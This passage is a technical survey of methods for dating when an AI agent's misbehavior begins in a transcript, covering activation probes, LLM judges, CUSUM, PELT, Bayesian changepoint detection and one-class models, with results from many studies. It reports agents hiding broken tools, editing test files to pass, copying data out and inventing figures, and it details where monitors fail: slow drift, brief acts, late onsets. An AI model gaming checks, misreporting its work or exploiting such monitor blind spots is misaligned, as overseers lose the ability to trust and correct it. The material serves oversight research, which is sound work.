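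*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied runs in which an agent, Qwen3-14B, met broken tools or missing files and either admitted the problem or covered it up. Using activations from the steps before the agent's behavior revealed its choice, Li and colleagues predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.89. Leaving out the last seven of those steps barely changed the score (0.90). But when they read runs from the beginning, the score rose gradually, from 0.51 at the earliest point to 0.80 after ten steps. An onset taken from such a curve depends heavily on the threshold. Some of the early weakness may also come from the detectors, which were trained on longer stretches and not adjusted for short ones.

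The timing can also depend on the model. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained small models on examples of reward hacking and tracked a probe's score through their reasoning. In Llama the score was high early and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. The probe had learned to distinguish a model trained on reward hacking from a normal one, so a high score at one point in the reasoning doesn't show that the hack happens there.

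Finally, a judge can rate how suspicious each step is. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges' scores can cluster at certain values, such as the ends of the scale. A sequence like 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 is poorly suited to methods designed for small, regular fluctuations. Judges also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the passage.

The scores also depend on how much of the transcript the judge sees around each step. In *Transect*, a transcript-analysis tool from the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had a model label the agent's activity at each output while showing it up to three outputs before and after. Across five repetitions, the model gave the same label every time for about 82% of outputs. If a judge scored suspicion with the same window, seeing the edited test at step 9 could raise the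 score of step 6 and make the onset appear three steps early.

### Tokens, steps and spans

An onset can't be located more precisely than the unit of measurement. Wilhelm and colleagues average their scores over blocks of 64 tokens, so they can locate a change only to within one block. For an agent's transcript, the step is usually the most practical unit, because an auditor can reread a step or restart the run from it. Long runs have so many steps that researchers often group them into spans, but an auditor given the correct span still has to read several steps to find the onset.

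Larger units also dilute brief misbehavior. If one step scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.17 over 12 steps and 0.11 over 100. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run, which obscured the anomalous steps, and F1 stayed below 0.70.

Taking the highest score instead, as Zhang and colleagues do for whole runs, avoids dilution but gives longer texts more chances of a stray high value. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a compromise, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It replaced probes that averaged over all tokens or read only the last one. Those probes were highly sensitive to response length, and the model in training easily evaded them as its responses grew.

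Dividing a transcript into spans requires a rule for where each span starts and ends. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), a coding agent declares each new hypothesis about a bug, and a span lasts until the next declaration. This is convenient for honest debugging, but an agent that switches to cheating has no reason to announce it.

Work by several agents is harder to put in order. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed, a main agent launched 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the 13 million tokens. On a timeline of the main agent's outputs, misbehavior inside a sub-agent can be located only by when the main agent launched that sub-agent and when it received the result.

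### Locating errors by span in TELBench

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models locate errors when the unit is a span. They studied mistakes in research tasks, not misconduct. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, for a total of 2,790 real runs.

To form spans, they joined each tool call to its result and started a new span when the agent changed its search target, the candidates it was considering, the time period, the standard of verification or the aim of its reasoning. Retries and reworded searches for the same thing stayed in one span. They labelled a span as an error if it introduced, relied on, amplified or finalized a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count as errors. Two language models proposed error spans, and two human experts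 checked them against the transcript.

The benchmark TELBench contains 1,000 runs, averaging 12 spans each, selected from 1,890 runs in which errors were found. A model receives the question and the spans and must identify all the error spans.

The paper's own method, DRIFT, tracks the agent's claims instead of judging spans one at a time. It lists each claim with the span that introduced it, the span where it first mattered and the later spans that used it. It checks whether the transcript supports each claim directly, supports it weakly, doesn't support it or contradicts it. Finally, it identifies the spans where the agent committed to an unsupported claim or built on one.

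| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, plain prompt | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT clearly helps with finding error spans, but even at its best it identifies the first error in fewer than one run in four. On the 400 harder runs, the best accuracy is 12%. Picking one of 12 spans at random would be right about 8% of the time, so the plain prompts do not do much better than guessing. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 percentage points in both error location and first-error accuracy, but the largest overall gain in first-error accuracy is 13.4 points. Newer models may well do better than these four.

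A model can find an error and still miss the onset. In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players, and it settled on the wrong match in the first span. In the seventh span, it used the winner's career dates to satisfy a clue about the loser. Most of the simpler methods flagged mainly the seventh span, where the contradiction is obvious. DRIFT with Claude or DeepSeek identified all four error spans, including the first.

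The spans are also long. If a run of 200 steps has 12 spans, naming the right one leaves about 17 steps to search.

### Honest changes of phase

Transcripts also change when the agent behaves honestly. An agent reads files, writes code, runs tests and reports, and each phase has its own tools, vocabulary and output length. A method that detects changes will find all the transitions between these phases. In the coding run, moving from reading to editing at step 4 changes the tool and the text about as much as the reward hack at step 9 does.

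Pilditch and colleagues applied their tool to a machine-learning research project in which the main agent produced 580 outputs. The tool divided these into 129 phases, with 128 changes between them. Even if one of those changes had been the start of misbehavior, the other 127 would have been false leads.

Recorded events explain only some of the phase changes. Of the 57 messages from the human operator, 18 had a phase change within three steps. If the changes had been spread evenly, about half of the messages would have had one that close by chance. The actual share is lower, probably because most messages came during a long stretch of setup work. With so few changes near operator messages, ignoring those changes would remove few false leads.

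The same thing happens within a step. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after every tool call because the model is reacting to new text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu grouped activations without labels, and the groups separated mathematical reasoning and example checking from later reasoning about the evaluator and from implementing an exploit. Thinking about how an answer will be tested can be innocent, so a change of group isn't proof of a hack.

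Phases also differ in how often they contain errors. Across all 2,790 runs, Wang and colleagues labelled 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent made a decision. A detector that flagged every such decision span would have been right about 60% of the time without checking whether the decisions were sound.

One remedy is to compare a step with the same phase in other runs. If $p(i)$ is the phase of step $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measurement in that phase, the adjusted value is

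$$r_i = \frac{z_i - \mu_{p(i)}}{\sigma_{p(i)}}.$$

Suppose a measurement averages 0.3 during coding and 0.6 during testing, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 when testing begins looks like a jump of three standard deviations, but after the adjustment the jump is zero.

Parts of this remedy exist. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* measures reasoning and action separately, and *What Resolve Rate Hides* assigns phases by fixed rules and compares a run with a chosen reference run. Both concern ordinary coding performance, so whether the remedy helps locate the start of a reward hack remains untested. The comparison runs also need to be free of the hack, because if most of them contain it, the adjustment will make it look normal.

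The other remedy is to measure how a step relates to the assigned task instead of what it is about. *Get my drift?* (2024) compared a model's activations after reading only the user's task with its activations after also reading outside text, to detect instructions an attacker had hidden in that text. *Trajectory Guard* trained embeddings to match runs with their tasks, which raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method was brittle to changes in transcript format.

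*Beyond Suspicious Steps* has the most direct test. In its runs, the agent uses legitimate tools at every step but departs from the user's task, for example to copy data out. The best of nine measurements of single steps reached an AUROC of 0.73, and entropy was close to chance. A language model also scored the same runs on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the assigned goal and had evidence for what it did. Those scores reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. Part of the gain may come from reading the whole run rather than from the three questions.

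The live version scores each step on the same three questions and adds up the deviations, giving older ones less weight. The test used 248 constructed runs averaging eight steps. With the two larger models tested, F1 for drift was above 93 (out of 100) in every setting, and at least 95.8% of honest runs raised no alarm. Scores also rose when honest runs were paired with the wrong task, which suggests that the monitor responds to the task and not just to unusual steps. But an alarm at any step counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how close the alarms came to the onset.

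The monitor did much worse, with a median F1 of 18, when an agent only appeared to stay on task, for instance by citing weak evidence or carrying on after the work was done. F1 was far higher on desktop tasks, where completion is usually visible on the screen, than on financial and clinical questions, where real and pretended checking can produce almost the same transcript.

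## Change-point methods

Once every step has a number, an auditor can look for a change point, a position in the sequence where the distribution of the numbers shifts, for instance because their average rises. Statisticians have worked on finding change points since the 1950s, originally for factory inspection. Their methods need no labelled examples of misbehavior, which is useful when step labels are scarce. However, they assume that the distribution shifts at the onset of misbehavior and stays shifted afterward.

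*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) divides the field into online methods, which try to detect a change as soon as it occurs, and offline methods, which work on the complete sequence. Online methods suit live monitoring, while offline methods suit auditing a finished transcript.

### A running sum of evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an online method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up how far the scores exceed a set level and never lets the total fall below zero. For scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the recursion is

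$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + z_i - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm comes at the first step where $S_i \ge h$. The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary fluctuations, and the threshold $h$ sets how much evidence an alarm requires.

Suppose a judge gives the 12 steps of the coding run the scores below, on a scale where honest steps average about zero. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.

| Step | Score | Score minus allowance | Running sum |
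|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 (alarm) |
| 11 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes at step 10. To date the onset, the auditor finds the last step where the sum was zero, step 7, and takes the next one, step 8, where the agent opened the test file and noted that it had permission to change the file. The detection delay is two steps. A rule that required a single score of 2 or more would have missed this run, because the highest score is 1.8.

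Probability theory justifies the allowance. If $p_0$ is the distribution of scores in honest work and $p_1$ the distribution during misbehavior, the ideal amount to add at each step is $\log(p_1(z_i)/p_0(z_i))$. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and $\delta$, this equals $\delta(z_i - \delta/2)$, so the allowance should be half the shift the auditor wants to catch, or 0.5 for a shift of 1.

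CUSUM updates once per observation, so a slow tool or a long wait for approval doesn't affect it. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) contrasts this with monitors that discount older observations by elapsed time, which are common in production. Those monitors can go wrong when an agent acts much faster or slower than the pace they were tuned for.

An auditor with the whole transcript can also try every possible cut into two parts and keep the one that leaves the scores closest to their own part's average. For a cut after step $t$, the misfit is

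$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}(z_i - \bar z_{1:t})^2 + \sum_{i=t+1}^{n}(z_i - \bar z_{t+1:n})^2.$$

With no cut, the misfit of the coding run's scores is 5.54. A cut after step 6 reduces it to 1.45, a cut after step 7 to 0.80 and a cut after step 8 to 1.86. The best cut is after step 7, where the average score rises from 0.09 to 1.36, so this method also puts the onset at step 8.

The agreement is reassuring, but both dates are sensitive to individual scores. If step 9 had scored −0.3 instead of 1.5, the running sum would have returned to zero there, and the alarm would have come at step 12 with the onset dated to step 10. The best two-part cut would also have moved to step 10. A single innocent-looking step after the onset can therefore make both methods date the onset too late.

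### Dividing a run into several parts

An agent can misbehave, stop and start again, so one cut may not be enough. With $m$ changes, the usual approach is to minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{part } j) + \beta m,$$

where $C$ is the misfit within a part and $\beta$ is a penalty for each change. Without the penalty, the best answer would be to make every step its own part.

The penalty $\beta$ determines how many onsets the method reports. In the coding run, $\beta = 1$ gives the single change at step 8. With $\beta = 5$ the method finds no change, because the cut reduces the misfit by only 4.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ it starts to fit noise, adding another cut after step 5 because the 0.2 reduction in misfit exceeds the penalty. Standard formulas for $\beta$ exist, but they rely on a model of how the scores vary, which an auditor may not have for a new kind of agent.

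Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, compare ways to search for the best division. Binary segmentation finds the best single cut, keeps it if it reduces the misfit by more than the penalty, and repeats the search within each part. It is fast but can miss the best division. Suppose nine steps have scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, as if the agent misbehaved for three steps and then returned to honest work. The misfit is 2 with no cut, 1.5 with the best single cut and 0 with two cuts. At a penalty of 0.8 per cut, binary segmentation finds no cuts, because the best single cut reduces the misfit by only 0.5. The best division has both cuts, which bring the misfit plus penalties down from 2 to 1.6.

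PELT, which stands for pruned exact linear time, always finds the best division. If $F(s)$ is the lowest cost for the first $s$ steps, then

$$F(s) = \min_{t < s}\,[\,F(t) + C(z_{t+1}, \dots, z_s) + \beta\,], \qquad F(0) = -\beta.$$

At each step $s$, the method considers earlier steps $t$ as possible locations of the last change. It permanently discards $t$ once $F(t) + C(z_{t+1}, \dots, z_s) \ge F(s)$, because a last change at $s$ will then always be at least as good. Some cost functions require an added constant in this test, but squared misfit doesn't. When changes keep occurring as the data grow, this pruning makes the computing time roughly proportional to the length of the sequence.

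A transcript of 200 steps has only about 20,000 possible segments to score, so speed hardly matters, even without pruning. For 100,000 tokens there are about five billion, so pruning is useful if the auditor works with tokens.

Truong and colleagues explain that, as a sequence gets longer, the estimated position of a change point is guaranteed to become accurate only as a fraction of the sequence's length. The error in steps generally doesn't shrink to zero, even in simple models, so an auditor should read the steps on either side of any estimated change point.

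### Giving short steps less weight

These formulas treat all scores as equally reliable, although a score based on a ten-word command is usually noisier than one based on a page of reasoning. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, deal with this problem in documents written partly by people and partly by language models. They score each sentence for signs of machine authorship and look for the points where the author changes. For a possible change after sentence $t$, they compute

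$$\sqrt{\frac{W_1 W_2}{W_1 + W_2}}\;\bigl|\bar z_1 - \bar z_2\bigr|,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the total weights before and after $t$, and $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_2$ are the weighted average scores. The ideal weight is one divided by the variance of the sentence's score, and the length of the sentence can stand in for it.

The unweighted method's error bound provably depends on the noisiest sentence in the document, so one very short sentence can make the bound much larger. With the ideal weights, the error is as small as any method can guarantee for the same scores, up to a constant factor. This error is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between human and machine scores, so halving the gap makes the uncertainty about the position roughly four times as wide.

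The methods were tested on 100 documents from each of three collections, with one change of author per document. They were scored by WindowDiff, a measure of segmentation error where lower is better.

| Method | WikiQA | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted change points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Each sentence classified separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
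| A language model asked to mark the segments | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Pooling evidence across neighboring sentences clearly helped, especially on News and Story. The weights added almost nothing when the units were sentences, but they helped when the units were paragraphs of very different lengths. Agent steps vary in length at least as much as those paragraphs.

For misbehavior, though, a step's length is a risky proxy for its reliability. Deleting a protected file takes only a few words, so a formula that weights steps by length would give almost no weight to the step that matters most. A change of author also affects every sentence that follows, whereas many steps after a reward hack look exactly like honest work.

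### Probabilities for each possible onset

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method that assigns probabilities to possible change points instead of choosing one. It tracks the run length $r$, the number of observations since the last change (not the length of the agent's run). At each step, the current stretch either continues, so that $r$ grows by one, or ends, so that $r$ returns to zero. The user sets the probability that it ends, called the hazard $H$, in advance. An auditor who expects one change every 100 steps would use $H = 0.01$.

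If $\pi_i^{(r)}$ is the probability that the model gives the new score after a stretch of $r$ observations, the updates are

$$P(r_i = r+1,\, z_{1:i}) = P(r_{i-1} = r,\, z_{1:i-1})\;\pi_i^{(r)}\,(1-H),$$

$$P(r_i = 0,\, z_{1:i}) = \sum_r P(r_{i-1} = r,\, z_{1:i-1})\;\pi_i^{(r)}\,H.$$

Dividing these values by their sum gives the probability of each run length.

Suppose the coding run has had seven calm steps and step 8 scores 1.2. That score might have a density of 0.02 if the calm stretch continues and 0.2 if a new stretch, with an unknown average, has begun. With a hazard of 0.01, the odds that a new stretch began at step 8 rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 10. If the next score is 30 times more likely under the new stretch, the odds become about 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the change came at step 8.

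This is useful to an auditor because it shows when steps 8 and 9 are almost equally likely and both need reading. But the probabilities are only as good as the hazard and the model of the scores. Adams and MacKay assumed that observations within a stretch are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that reads its own earlier output at every step. They demonstrated the method on stock returns, the dates of coal-mine explosions, and 4,050 measurements from a drilled well, which is far more than the number of steps in most transcripts.

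### The shortest possible delay

A lower threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. The usual measure of false alarms in this field is the average run length, $\gamma$, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any online method can react at a given $\gamma$:

$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}\right].$$

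$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two regimes, the average evidence each observation provides once the misbehavior has begun. In the formula, a detector must collect $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence and receives $D$ units per step. CUSUM with the ideal increments reaches the limit as $\gamma$ grows.

For normal distributions that differ only in their mean, $D$ is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. This gives the following approximate delays, in steps.

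| Shift in the average score | $D$ | One false alarm per 1,000 steps | One per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 55 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In a 40-step run, a measurement that shifts by half a standard deviation is of little use for a live alarm at either false-alarm rate. Better measurements shorten the detection delay much more than looser thresholds do. Increasing the shift from one standard deviation to two cuts the delay by three quarters, whereas tolerating ten times as many false alarms cuts it by only a quarter. The false-alarm rates are per step, so an auditor who wants few false alarms per transcript needs a stricter threshold for longer transcripts.

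The limit is based on Lorden's measure, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible scores before the change. The simple formula also assumes independent observations. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data, work reviewed in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025). Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors of language models need this extension because each exchange depends on the ones before it. The limit applies only to live alarms. A retrospective auditor can date an onset to before the alarm, although a small shift makes that date uncertain too.

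### Hallucinations caught one token at a time

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied Lorden's limit to hallucinations. Hallucinations are errors in generated text, not misconduct by an agent, but people had labelled the exact tokens where they began, and such labels are rare for reward hacking. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contained at least one hallucination. The detectors used 33 measurements for each token, including text statistics and token probabilities.

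Itkin estimated $D$ at about 3.5. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is therefore $\ln(100)/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens, and the detectors were much slower than that.

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
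| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The two fastest detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to detect an onset, but caught under a third of the onsets. Those delays are misleadingly short because they exclude the missed onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The allowed false-alarm rate was also high, at one per 100 tokens. The texts average about 120 tokens, so that is roughly one false alarm in every clean text.

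Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from scoring each token better, which saved 12.9 tokens. Adding up the evidence saved another 4.5, and the recurrent network's use of earlier text saved 1.9, which is within the noise. A likely reason for the remaining gap is that hallucination changed the spread of the measurements more than their average. The shift in the average accounted for only 0.40 of the 3.5 units of evidence, and a running sum of scores mostly detects such shifts. Measurements for misbehavior may have the same problem, so it would help to check for it when choosing one.

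### Prediction errors in 2,823 agent runs

The largest test on agents is Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). It covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with three agent frameworks, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the results concern task failures, such as corrupted tool results, that Dubey introduced at known steps. One of these failures is goal drift.

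The basic version of the monitor turns each step into 43 numbers that describe its text, the model's uncertainty and the action. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers. The monitor measures how far the prediction was off, compares that error $q_i$ with the errors in healthy runs, and adds up the excess:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + z(q_i) - \kappa).$$

Dubey's method keeps a separate sum for text, uncertainty and action and uses the largest of the three, because averaging them would hide a change that affects only one. Dubey set the threshold from healthy runs, usually so that about 5% of them would raise an alarm.

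Detection rates varied widely with the type of failure. The ranges below cover nine sets of real agent runs, not all of which contain every type.

| Introduced failure | Share of runs caught |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions in a loop | 48–100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | 66–86% in four of the five sets that include it |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| The wrong document | 0–20% |

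The goal-drift result is encouraging, but it applies to abrupt changes of goal. Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested missed slow drift. A language-model judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift it was given but only 18% of the runs with corrupted content. The monitor caught every run with corrupted content in that set, so the two methods miss different problems.

Dubey compared the running sum with a simpler detector that measures how unusual each step is, without any memory of earlier steps. The running sum's advantage was much larger when more steps followed the onset. It caught 9 percentage points more of the introduced failures when at most three steps followed, and 40 points more when nine or more did.

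The same weakness appeared in AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs from another project. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of the 771 failed ones, about the same as random flagging. It caught 51% of the failed runs with at least nine steps left, but there were only 53 of these. It caught none of the runs with three or fewer steps left, which made up 61% of the failures.

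ATBench, another outside dataset, is more relevant to misbehavior because its runs are labeled safe or unsafe. The monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It did best when agents took actions beyond what the task justified (51%) and worst when they gave inaccurate information (4%). This suggests it would be poor at detecting deception, which usually occurs in what the agent says.

The monitor also failed when Dubey fitted it to runs by Qwen2.5 7B and then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks. The AUROC fell to 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs brought the AUROC to 0.885. An operator who changes the model or its settings therefore needs a new set of runs known to be healthy, and an auditor investigating an unfamiliar agent may not have one.

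Failures that arose naturally were much harder to detect than introduced ones. In 30 runs without introduced failures, 11 went wrong: seven agents stopped without an answer, three invented a figure and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented figures. Their AUROC for all 11 failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to rate the failed runs as more normal than the healthy ones. Even after Dubey matched the healthy comparison runs to the same sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied a model's output is), 36% of healthy runs raised an alarm. The sample is tiny, and a planned follow-up with 55 runs produced only two invented figures, too few to test detection.

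Simple checks did better than the monitor. One uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reports, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures in one set with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. They work because the tasks have a checkable total and a known list of calls. A third check tests whether a tool's result has a valid form. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content. Overall it flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the onset.

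Dubey also used the recalculation and required-call checks to decide which runs to repair. Restarting a flagged run from its last fact-gathering step and telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45% of the wrong runs. Restarting from the same step without telling the agent rescued 16%.

Most of Dubey's figures for the statistical monitor count the runs in which it raised an alarm, so they show little about how well the last zero of the running sum would locate the onset.

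### Late, early and brief misbehavior

After a late onset, there may not be enough steps for the sum to reach its threshold. In the worked sequence, the scores after the onset exceed the allowance by 0.86 on average, so the sum takes about three steps to reach a threshold of 2. The deception in the coding run begins with the final message, which leaves only one step. In the short research runs that Huang and colleagues labelled, the typical onset came at about the sixth of eight steps, which usually left about three observations, counting the onset itself.

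When misbehavior begins very early, the method has no honest stretch to use for comparison. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem when studying loss of accuracy, rather than misconduct, in 100-turn conversations where three models had to keep track of things such as budgets and stock levels. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed equally easy.

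Şenol tested CUSUM and four other detectors on accuracy and five other measures of response quality, mostly averaged over 20 turns. The other detectors were Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM; EWMA, which tracks an average that gives more weight to recent values; DDM, which detects a rising error rate; and ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of an adjustable window. Accuracy began falling at turn 1, even in the conversations meant to represent normal behavior. For accuracy, most combinations of detector and settings had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5% of those conversations. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned increases in difficulty within 33 turns.

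Replacing the history with a correct summary removed the early collapse, but detection remained poor. A CUSUM on accuracy, developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others, caught 6 of 18 changes in one and 1 of 18 in the other, partly because the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without that restriction caught 14 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B, but also raised an alarm in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty had not changed. A programming error prevented ADWIN from raising any alarms, but correcting it did not change the conclusions.

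In simulations, these detectors caught 80% of changes in a single 100-turn conversation only when accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points or more. Pooling 18 conversations reduced the required drop to 10 points. An operator could use pooling to detect that a new model version behaves worse, but not to locate the onset in one transcript, because each run goes wrong at a different step.

Some measures also moved in the wrong direction. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike, so a monitor that looks for erratic answers would have rated the failing model as increasingly stable.

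The running sum can miss brief misbehavior. If the edited test at step 9 scored 1.5 and every other step scored zero, the sum would rise to 1.0, fall to 0.5 and return to zero without an alarm. One forbidden act followed by normal work is an outlier, not a change of regime. A rule that flags every edit to a test file would catch the edit immediately.

### Slow drift and innocent shifts

Gradual drift can stay below the allowance for a long time. Suppose an agent starts to drift at step 1 and its score rises by 0.02 at every step. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the running sum stays at zero through step 25 and raises the alarm at step 39. Dating the onset from the last zero gives step 26, which is 25 steps too late. A smaller allowance would reduce this error but let ordinary fluctuations build up in the sum. Monitors based on prediction errors are also weak against slow drift,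 because the agent remains predictable from one step to the next.

CUSUM and PELT can flag innocent changes of phase as onsets of misbehavior. Lowering CUSUM's threshold or PELT's penalty would add more of these false onsets.

### Naturally occurring reward hacking and deception

No published study appears to apply CUSUM, PELT or Bayesian online detection to naturally occurring reward hacking or deception inside agent transcripts. The closest work dates the onset of reward hacking during training, where each observation summarizes a model's behavior at one stage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on planted quirks, an agent searched for the onset by sampling early, middle and late versions of the model and then narrowing the range. In one run, it placed the onset at step 115, one step before the reference. In another, it recognized the hacking in the final version but checked too few earlier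 versions, so it dated the onset to the end of training.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead predicts, before a training run begins, when reward hacking will become dominant. Its simulator, fitted to a handful of smaller runs, predicted the median onset with an average error of about 11%. Neither result carries over to transcripts, because an agent's run happens only once, while researchers can sample many answers from each stage of training.

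To work on real hacks, these methods also need a score that rises when hacking begins, and the transcript may not provide one. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the transcript and the reported outcome, and asked whether each run contained reward hacking. The model was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the clean ones. To label the runs, the researchers also used evidence the model was not given, including the grader's source code, the record of how the reward was calculated and the setup of the test environment. If a judge's step scores were as poor as the model's verdicts, adding them up would not reveal the onset.

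## Models trained only on normal runs

An auditor can fit a one-class model to normal runs only, then score each step of a new run by how far it departs from them. Because the model compares the run with other runs, it can catch misbehavior that begins at step 1. A change-point method can't, because it compares a run with its own earlier steps. The one-class model needs no step labels and can flag a single odd step, even the last one, but it does need a reference set of runs that are actually normal. Dubey's monitor combined the two approaches by adding up a run's departures from normal runs.

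The simplest one-class model describes normal steps by their average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the measurements vary together. It scores a step with measurements $h$ by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Suppose an auditor measures two things about each attempted repair in a set of honest coding runs: how many more tests pass afterwards, and how many lines of the function changed. These measures have a correlation of 0.8. A repair one standard deviation above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05 from the mean. A repair one standard deviation above average on tests and one below on lines has a distance of 3.16, although neither number is unusual by itself. The edited test in the coding run would stand out because one more test passes while the function stays the same.

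### How OAT scores a step

Yeh and colleagues propose OAT, which also takes the order of steps into account. They built it to find the steps that contributed to a task failure, not to find misconduct.

OAT first turns each step into 64 numbers, $h_t$. It processes the run with a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, averages the last layer's activations over all the tokens in the step, and compresses the result.

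Next, OAT treats the steps as points on a continuous path from the user's request to the end of the run, with step $t$ of $T$ at time $u_t = t/T$. It models how these paths normally move with a neural differential equation, in which a small neural network learns the direction and speed of movement at every moment. Following these from the starting point traces out the whole path. The basic version starts from the user's request alone, so it predicts only one path per request, even though an agent can do most tasks properly in several ways.

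A neural controlled differential equation deals with this by also feeding in how the actual run is moving. If $X$ is a smooth curve through the run's actual steps, the model's internal state $z$ follows

$$z(u) = z(0) + \int_0^u f(v, z(v))\,\frac{dX}{dv}\,dv,$$

where $f$ is the small network. The computer works through this in short stretches, and in each one the new state is the old state plus $f$ times the change in $X$. A linear map then converts the state into a reconstruction $\hat h_t$ of each step. During training, the network adjusts until its reconstructions match the steps of successful runs. The method depends on the network learning only the movements that occur in those runs, because a network that could copy any movement would reproduce mistakes just as well.

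Runs from an unfamiliar setting can have much larger or stranger movements than the training runs, which would distort the state. OAT therefore uses a second small network, called a gate, to multiply each component of the movement by a number between 0 and 1. In tests, the gate raised AUROC by 0.172 on unfamiliar runs and lowered it by 0.028 on familiar ones.

The anomaly score of a step is its reconstruction error,

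$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2.$$

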